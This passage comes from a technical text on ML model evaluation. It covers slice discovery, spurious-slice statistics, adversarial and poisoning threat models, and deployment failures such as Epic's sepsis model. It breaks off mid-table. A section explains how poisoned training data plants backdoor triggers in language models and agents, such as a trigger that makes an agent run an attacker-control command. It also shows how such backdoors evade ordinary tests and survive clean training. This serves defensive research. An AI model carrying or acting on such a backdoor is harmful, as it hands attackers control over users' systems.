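d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one sphere of high loss at a time. Their method uses the embeddings from the tested model's own final hidden layer and gives example i the weight

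k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where x_i is its embedding, μ is the centre of the sphere, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum S. Without that minimum, the sphere would shrink to the single worst example. The researchers set S to 2 percent of the dataset for images and 5 percent for other data. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the examples already inside the sphere and search again.

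One test of Spotlight used a model that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces. The first five spheres contained mostly profile views, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, although the search used no labels for age, race or pose. In a test on product reviews, the first sphere contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English consistently classified as negative. A simple program could recognise Spanish text and send it elsewhere.

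The individual reviews with the highest losses were much less useful, because almost all of them had wrong labels. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. Spotlight searches for whole regions of high loss, so it skips isolated labelling errors like this one, but it would still report a region where many labels are wrong.

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, instead assigns all the examples to slices at once. It takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar model trained on medical data and text. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. The probability that an example belongs to slice j is proportional to

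P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the example's embedding, y is its correct label, ŷ is the tested model's answer, and γ sets how much the label and answer count. Suppose two slices are equally common and an image's embedding fits both equally well. Neither slice contains birds, but the model reports a bird in 90 percent of the first slice's images and 10 percent of the second's. If it reports a bird in this image, the odds that the image belongs to the first slice are 1 to 1 when γ is 0, 9 to 1 when γ is 1, and 81 to 1 when γ is 2. A higher γ therefore gives purer groups of errors, though their members may have less in common.

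This lets Domino separate kinds of mistake that Spotlight can group together, since a false alarm and a missed case can have the same loss. Domino can also suggest a description of each slice. It averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test included at least one known slice on which the model did badly because the slice was rare in training, lacked a shortcut feature or had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36 percent of these slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests on photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35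 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the known slices. On photographs with a shortcut, a much simpler method did better, sorting examples by their correct label and the model's answer without using embeddings. This can work because if a model treats sky as a sign of a bird, most of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky. An evaluator should probably look through the false alarms and the missed cases separately before trying a more complex method.

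### Slices that fail by chance

A search through many slices will find some with high error rates even if the model has no failure regions. Suppose that an evaluator divides a test set into 1,000 slices of 50 examples, and that the model's true error rate is 5 percent in every slice. The average slice contains 2.5 errors. The probability that a slice contains at least 8, an observed error rate of 16 percent or more, is

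P(X ≥ 8) = Σ_{k=8}^{50} C(50, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(50−k) ≈ 0.0032

About three of the 1,000 slices will therefore look at least three times as bad as the average. Someone who examined them would probably find a property that many of their images share, and might delay a launch because of it.

Suppose that five more slices have a true error rate of 20 percent. About four of these will also show 16 percent or more, so the evaluator has seven suspicious slices, three of them false. Testing 50 new examples from each will usually separate them. A slice with a true error rate of 20 percent has an 81 percent chance of reaching 16 percent again, while a slice with a true rate of 5 percent has a 0.3 percent chance. The evaluator should also estimate the error rate from the new examples alone, because the slice was picked for its high first result, which is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

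A stricter threshold on the original data is a poor substitute. Requiring at least 11 errors out of 50 would keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 slices below 5 percent, but it would flag a slice with a true error rate of 20 percent only 42 percent of the time.

A search can also consider far more slices than it reports. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about 3.5 billion possible slices, since each attribute can be yes, no or ignored. Spotlight and Domino draw the boundaries of their slices after seeing the errors, so correcting only for the number of reported slices would be too weak. Testing the slices on new examples avoids this problem because those examples had no influence on the boundaries.

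### Turning slices into correct descriptions

Slice discovery usually produces a group of images, and someone has to decide what they have in common. In earlier evaluations, researchers often counted a slice as useful if people could find a description that fitted most of its images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model did underperform on images that matched such descriptions.

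In a user study, 15 people examined 40 slices from a model that detects everyday objects in photographs. Some slices came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, which clusters simplified embeddings together with the model's predicted probabilities, and others were random samples of the model's errors, included for comparison. Participants looked at 20 images from a slice, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted their description.

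The researchers then checked 180 of these hypotheses. For each one, they used CLIP to find candidate images and labelled up to 40 that fitted the description. They compared the model's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was lower on the matching images by more than a chosen margin.

Participants were more likely to form a correct hypothesis from Domino's or PlaneSpot's slices than from randomly chosen errors. However, the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct, and participants often described the same slice differently.

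A slice that is easy to describe can still mislead if it contains only the model's mistakes, as with the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet-A. For example, a slice of missed stop signs in snow does not show that the detector misses stop signs unusually often in snow. A company that assumed so might needlessly postpone its launch in cold regions.

The study was small and used photographs that anyone can interpret. CLIP may also have favoured the clearest examples of each description, so the measured gaps might not apply to borderline cases. A few of the successes could be due to chance, because with accuracy around 70 percent and a margin of 20 points, about 1 in 100 groups with no real problem would pass the check. Even if the rates differ in other settings, the results are a good reason to test every description on new images, however well it fits the old ones.

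### Subsets where better models do worse

OODSelect, a method from researchers at MIT, looks for inputs on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. Across many shifted test sets, overall accuracy rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, which people have often taken as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this relation also holds within parts of those test sets (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, NeurIPS 2025).

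They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings. For each model, they measured ordinary accuracy and recorded which shifted examples it got right. They then chose a subset size S and searched for the S shifted examples on which the models' accuracy had the lowest correlation with their ordinary accuracy.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

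corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

Here a contains the models' ordinary accuracies and b(s) contains their accuracies on the weighted examples, both on the scale that makes the usual relation linear. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The researchers used 60 percent of the models for the search, 20 percent to choose its settings, and the remaining 20 percent to calculate the final correlations.

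The table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | What is new in the test | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding any abnormality on chest X-rays | Hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
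| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Naming objects in photographs (VLCS) | Source of the photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Naming objects in pictures (PACS) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.85 both on all the chest X-rays together and on a random 30,000, but −0.99 on a selected subset of 30,000. In larger selected subsets, the negative correlation weakened to −0.46 at 55,000 X-rays and practically disappeared at 60,000.

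The overall result can hide such a large subset. Suppose model A is right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of the patients and 50 percent of the time on the rest, while model B is right 68 and 80 percent of the time on the same two groups. B is more accurate overall, at 71 percent to A's 65, though it is slightly worse on most patients. A correlation measures only how consistent such a pattern is across models, so the loss of accuracy could be small even with a correlation of −0.99.

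Press coverage made the result sound stronger than it is. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. Those percentages describe the largest subsets, where the correlation can be fairly weak. With a correlation of −0.46, ordinary accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' accuracy on the subset, so the best model on average need not be close to the worst there. The claim is much closer to the truth for the 30,000 X-rays, which are 42 percent of the set.

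### Shortcuts, hard examples and wrong labels

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to shortcuts. The subsets might instead just contain hard or mislabelled examples, so the researchers also selected the examples that models got wrong most often. If every model gets an image wrong, a model's ordinary accuracy doesn't affect its result on that image, so the correlation should be about zero. It was zero for the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, compared with −0.93 for the 1,000 that OODSelect chose. Larger sets of misclassified X-rays gave moderately negative correlations, reaching −0.44 at 7,500, but the correlation for OODSelect's 7,500 was −0.98.

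This is good evidence that OODSelect doesn't just collect the hardest cases, but it doesn't rule out wrong labels. Weak models' predictions may match a wrong label when stronger models' predictions don't. Land and Bikel used this pattern to find faulty benchmark questions. The new hospital might also use a different standard for calling an X-ray abnormal, and models that had learned the old standard well would then do worse even if they didn't rely on a shortcut.

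Two other results are some evidence against these explanations. About 39 percent of the selected X-rays were labeled as having no abnormality, compared with 38 percent of the full set, so the better models were not just calling more patients ill. The researchers also tested models that match images to text and had no specific training for these tasks. Among these models, ordinary accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, the better models of this type should have done worse too. But these models may have seen the public datasets, including the labels, during training. Having doctors relabel a random sample of the selected X-rays would be a better test.

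The paper reports that outliers do not explain the trends, because rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, give similar results. The results are similar for the chest X-rays, but for 1,000 slides from hospital 5 the ordinary correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is 0.35, so the claim is doubtful for small subsets of that hospital's slides.

The subsets are also hard to describe. In the wildlife data, the selected bobcat photographs included infrared images and partly hidden animals, while the rejected ones more often showed a centred animal in daylight. In the X-ray data, a label for certain conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68 percent of the selected patients and 61 percent of all patients. By those figures, the subset includes about 86 percent of patients with the label but also about 63 percent of those without it, so a doctor could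 not use the label to decide which patients need a different model.

Automatic descriptions did not solve this, and the researchers did not find them reliable. For one subset of ordinary photographs, the suggestions included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers also tried selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP. Better models usually still did better on these images, so a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs might miss many of the cases OODSelect finds.

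The final correlations come from models that were not used in the search, so the pattern is not specific to the models used to find it. It weakened but did not disappear when the search and the final check used different families of architecture. However, both used the same examples. OODSelect returns a list of test images but no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset, so a hospital cannot confirm the result on new patients until someone finds a description of the subset. The published subsets are most useful for comparing models, and they save other researchers from having to train thousands of models themselves.

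### Regions with few or no examples

A search can only find failures in the data it covers. Yu and colleagues give this limit as their reason for generating new images with RiskyDiff. If a kind of input accounts for 1 in 10,000 inputs in use, a random test set of 5,000 inputs has a 61 percent chance of containing none of it.

A handful of examples may not be enough either. A set of 50,000 images would contain about five images of the kind that occurs once in 10,000, but a Spotlight region of 2 percent has a total weight of at least 1,000 images. Five failures would add at most half a percentage point to the region's error rate, so the search would be unlikely to select that region.

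SpRAy clusters heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the model's answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it similarly struggled to identify groups when the relevant features were complex or one group was very small. The shortage of examples from rare groups also made it hard to choose between corrected models. With only three examples, a model that gets half of such inputs wrong still has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

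d'Eon and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues both warn that a search with no findings could give people a false sense of security. A cheap precaution is to list the conditions in the system's operational domain and count the test examples for each. Where the count is zero or close to it, the evaluator has to collect or generate examples, because no search method can make up for them.

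## Tests against an attacker: altered inputs and poisoned training data

An input that causes a failure but almost never occurs is hard to find by searching a test set, and it usually does little harm because it is so rare. But an attacker who knows about it can supply it on purpose, and an attacker who can alter the training data can create the weakness.

An evaluator therefore has to assess separately how the model behaves under a shift that nobody chose, when someone alters its inputs to make it fail (an evasion attack), and when someone has altered its training data (a poisoning attack).

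| | Ordinary shift | Evasion attack | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | Conditions the training data did not cover | A change that someone chose because the model fails on it | Examples that taught the model to misbehave |
| Stage at which it enters | Use | Use | Training, often long before any harm |
| What a test measures | Average error on the new data | Worst case within a permitted change | How often a hidden trigger works, or how much overall quality falls |
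| Usual remedies | Data from the new conditions, or a narrower operational domain | Training on altered inputs, limits on who can send inputs | Control over data sources, limits on what the model can do |

"Adversarial robustness" usually means resistance to altered inputs. A model can do very well on tests of this and still contain a hidden trigger planted through its training data, because the tests do not examine that data. Adversarial filtering, despite its name, involves no attacker. For example, ImageNet-A was built by adversarial filtering, and its photographs are unaltered.

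Even careful papers can mix up the terms for altered inputs and poisoned training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) separate attacks during use from contamination during training, but at one point call unusual inputs during use "inference-time data poisoning".

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a model is "robust to attack" has no definite meaning.

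*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with full access to the model, who can change each value in a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time) by a small, fixed amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples and wants the model to behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only add documents to the web text used for training, and does not know the model's design or how its developer will train it later.

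Tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with full access can calculate which small change to an input raises the model's loss fastest, while an outsider can only send inputs and observe the outputs. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tests its image classifiers against both kinds of attacker. It also uses OODRobustBench, a benchmark that includes six types of attack the models were not trained to resist, some with larger changes than usual. A model that resists slight changes to every pixel may still fail if someone puts a sticker on the object, so a good score applies only to the threat model tested.

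### Worst-case error

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, define the two accuracies side by side. With P as the familiar distribution and Q as a new one, they are

acc_shift = E_(x,y)∼Q [ 1(f(x) = y) ]

acc_attack = E_(x,y)∼P [ 1(f(x + δ_x) = y) ], with ‖δ_x‖ < ε

Here 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and δ_x is the change smaller than ε that raises the model's loss on x the most. The attack test therefore uses the worst version of each ordinary input, whereas the shift test uses new inputs unaltered.

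A model can fail far more often when an attacker chooses the change to an input than when the change is random. Suppose there are 100 permitted changes to an image, and each one independently has a 1 percent chance of making the model fail. A random change makes the model fail 1 percent of the time. An attacker who can try all 100 and pick one that works makes it fail on 63 percent of images.

An attack can also combine many tiny effects. If a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, random changes of ±0.01 to every pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 1. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the total by 100. Heinrich and colleagues give a similar explanation for real networks, which behave roughly like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly.

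Evaluators usually can't check every permitted change to an input, so they use an algorithm to search for one that makes the model fail. The measured accuracy is then an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search could find more failures. The standard defence, adversarial training, runs such a search during training and teaches the model to answer correctly on the altered inputs.

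### A trigger that natural test data will miss

A poisoned model with a backdoor misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a billion ordinary inputs. The chance of finding it at least once among a million natural test inputs is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percent. A test would need about three billion inputs to have a 95 percent chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every input they send. Testing on data from a new country or hospital does not help unless the trigger happens to be more common there. A clean out-of-distribution test is therefore almost no evidence about a planted trigger.

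The trigger also makes it harder to calculate risk as exposure times failure rate times harm. Suppose the model always fails on the trigger and each failure causes a million units of harm. At its natural frequency, the trigger adds 0.001 units of expected harm per input. If an attacker puts it in one input in 10,000, it adds 100. The attacker now chooses the exposure, and will prefer inputs where failure is likely and harmful, so the operator can't read exposure from old records. The operator has to estimate who would gain from an attack and how many inputs they could send.

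Bounds on the error rate in the worst subpopulation don't solve this. They cover only subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. If an attacker puts a trigger that normally occurs in one in a billion inputs into every input, α would have to be a billionth to cover the attack. The upper limit on the error rate is then 100 percent for any model that makes even one mistake in a million tests.

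Sometimes the victim's own inputs contain the trigger, so the attacker does not have to supply it. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger made of ordinary text likely to occur on a chosen victim's computers. Suppose a trigger appears in one in a billion inputs overall, but only at a single firm, which sends one in 100,000 of all inputs. It then appears in one in 10,000 of that firm's inputs, and an average over all users would understate the danger to the firm by a factor of 100,000.

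Experiments confirm that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained language models on poisoned data, then trained them further as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that gave the attacker control. Before agent training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. After agent training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the unpoisoned model. On versions of the test tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts.

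A tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger may still miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally.

A backdoor is easier to notice when the attacker uses too much poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in agents during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2 percent of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models tended to misbehave even without the trigger, so an evaluator could catch them without knowing what it was.

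Some poisoning has no trigger and makes the model worse overall, which ordinary tests can detect. Halder and colleagues corrupted a share ε of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. This loss was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where a was not a whole number. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In one version of their simplified model, a is below 1, so a tenth of the poison does more than a tenth of the damage. These results concern average quality, so they can't be used to predict how often a hidden trigger would work.

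### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. Larger models are trained on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that share, and poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

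The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the larger models trained on much more clean data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

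The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack did not work reliably on any model with only 100.

The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

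Two other experiments gave similar results. One trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This is strong evidence that extra clean data does not dilute these backdoors much, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough to make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. In its own account of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly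 weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the behaviour and the type of training. In *SilentCall*, no agent acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data, and attacks often succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

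Hu and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then gave each model three further rounds of clean training to make it a useful agent. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally at the victim | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
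|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the natural trigger, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first round of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last. Developers therefore can't rely on clean training to remove a backdoor. The chance of success on a single attempt is lower, but an attacker whose trigger appears in many conversations needs to succeed only once.

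This attack used far more poison than the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005 percent of their data was 2,500 documents, so the full 0.1 percent would be about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs. With the full amount of poison, the run used for this comparison reached 20.0 percent, while the average across runs was 10.5 percent. The success rate rose with model size across the three models tested, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for much larger models.

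If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, filters have to be very thorough. Suppose an attacker plants 5,000 documents and 250 are enough. A filter that removes 90 percent of them leaves 500, so the attack still works. But Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, and that defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

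Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what an agent can do. An operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions don't depend on knowing the trigger. They are less useful for a model that gives advice, because harmful advice is harder to recognise than a forbidden command.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

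Taori and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers and found little sign that adversarial training helps under ordinary shifts. The correlation between resistance to altered images and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. If adversarial training taught a model to ignore irrelevant detail in general, it should help under these shifts too.

The results were different on two video datasets, where each classifier was scored on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames that people can barely tell apart. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate on this test than their accuracy on the original frames would predict. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like the original and altered images in adversarial training.

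A model above the trend can still be less accurate on shifted data than one trained normally, because adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy and the trend predicts lower accuracy on shifted data for such models. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate than normally trained ones on one video dataset and 0.7 points less accurate on the other. The clearest exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart.

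Gokhale and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether methods meant to help with ordinary shifts also protect against altered inputs. They tested the methods on natural language inference, question answering and handwritten digit recognition. The table shows average accuracy on the two language tasks.

| Training method | Inference, shifted | Inference, altered | Questions, shifted | Questions, altered |
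|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.7% | 79.7% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| More source datasets | 63.3% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Automatically varied examples | 63.1% | 80.0% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
| Methods to counter known biases | 63.4% | 80.1% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Only the tenth of the data left by AFLite | 65.8% | 64.3% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

More data improved results on shifted questions by almost 10 points, but on altered questions by only 1.4. Countering biases raised accuracy on shifted digit images from 46.0 to 68.7 percent, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it also helped against attacks.

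Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data hurts resistance to attack on all three tasks. For sentence inference, the filtered model scored 64.3 percent on altered test sentences and only 62.6 percent on unaltered ones, which suggests that it is weaker overall rather than especially easy to fool. The altered sentences in the table are also a mild test, because they come from fixed operations, such as swapping letters or replacing words, that are the same for every model. A second test, which searched for changes that fooled each model, found a smaller difference. It took about 51 attempts to fool the filtered inference model and 54 to fool the ordinary one.

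Newer evidence is more favourable to adversarial training. Heinrich and colleagues trained bird-recognition models on recordings of individual birds, then tested them on soundscape recordings with different microphones, background noise and overlapping songs. Adversarial training improved their main accuracy measure by up to a relative 10.5 percent, which would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44. It also made the models more resistant to attack. However, accuracy on shifted data can rise either because a model is more robust or because it is better overall. Taori and colleagues' measure tries to separate the two.

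Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. In their theoretical model, each input has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. An attacker can shift each feature by ε against the correct label. If the features have typical sizes μ₁ and μ₂, their average agreement with the label after the attack is

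core: μ₁ − ε  spurious: (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε

Suppose both features have size 1, the spurious one matches the label 70 percent of the time, and ε is 0.2. The attack cuts the core feature's average signal by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, and the spurious feature's by half, from 0.4 to 0.2. Training on the altered data should therefore shift the model towards the core feature.

Suppose now that the spurious feature matches 95 percent of the time and has size 2, with ε still at 0.5. The core feature loses half of its signal and the spurious one loses 28 percent, so the same training should make the model rely more on the shortcut. Wang and colleagues reach the same general conclusion with a fuller analysis and experiments on synthetic data. Altered inputs help when the spurious link is moderate, but when it is very strong they help only if the core feature is easier to learn. For most real datasets, nobody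 knows these quantities in advance, so an operator has to measure performance under shift and under attack separately.

### Whether an attack is a distribution shift

Surveys disagree about how to classify attacks. The 2023 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues counts altered text as out-of-distribution. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) instead puts distribution shift under natural perturbations and treats adversarial attacks as a separate challenge. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) also uses two main categories, adversarial and natural robustness, though it lists OODRobustBench as testing both.

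The broad definition, which counts attacks as distribution shifts, is mathematically correct. If an attacker alters inputs, the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the training data, the model is trained on (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q the poisoned one, and then used mostly on data from P. The definition is also useful because real attacks can coincide with ordinary shifts. A model that resists altered images from one hospital's scanner may not resist them from another's. OODRobustBench tests for such failures by attacking models on shifted datasets.

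The case for testing attacks separately from natural changes such as fog is that an attacker responds to the model and its defences. An attack may become more common after someone publishes it, whereas publishing a detector's error rate in fog doesn't affect how often fog occurs. An average over a fixed test distribution can't capture this, even if that distribution includes some attacks.

Calling the trigger in a poisoning attack "out-of-distribution" can be misleading. The trigger was in the training data, so an input that contains it may resemble the poisoned model's training data, and an out-of-distribution detector could fail to flag it.

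For decisions about use, it is more helpful to consider altered inputs and poisoned training data separately, because the evidence and the remedies differ. A firm that runs a sorting machine in a closed factory may reasonably skip tests with altered inputs if nobody outside can reach the camera. But if the firm built the machine on a downloaded model, someone could have poisoned the model's training data before the download.

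## Failures observed after deployment

In all the tests so far, someone chooses the inputs in advance. Once a system is in use, inputs arrive at their real frequencies and mistakes do real harm, so an operator can begin to measure the exposure and harm that test sets leave out. But the operator has much less control than a tester. Several conditions may change at once, the right answer is often unknown, and people report only some of the failures they see.

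### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, so a patient who developed sepsis had only a 63 percent chance of scoring higher than one who did not. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

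Epic's own figures were much better, partly because the company defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order may be correct but comes too late to help much.

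In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting when each one switched to it. The old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

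| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the new model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row matters because the study excluded patients who had no blood count, without which the model's early scores are unreliable. At Michigan, catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching only about 42 percent of all cases. The thresholds also give a reason not to copy another hospital's settings, although the scores are not strictly comparable because each site had adjusted its own copy of the model.

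Even data from real use can misstate a model's accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed counted as a patient without sepsis. Suppose the model flagged 60 of 100 recorded cases and 5 of another 20 that doctors overlooked. Its recorded catch rate would be 60 percent, but its true rate would be about 54 percent. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

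An earlier out-of-distribution test on old records could probably have found most of the original model's weaknesses without putting any patient at risk. It would have needed records from several hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of the original model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model could have looked fine at a single new hospital. The evaluators would also have needed a clinical definition of sepsis and the time when doctors first suspected it. With the old billing-code labels, much of the problem could have gone unnoticed even in a new hospital's data.

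Finding the failure did not end its use. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia classifier studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example of what can go wrong after deployment, although no hospital had put it into use. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained the classifier on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and also tested it on images from the third system, in Indiana.

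| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
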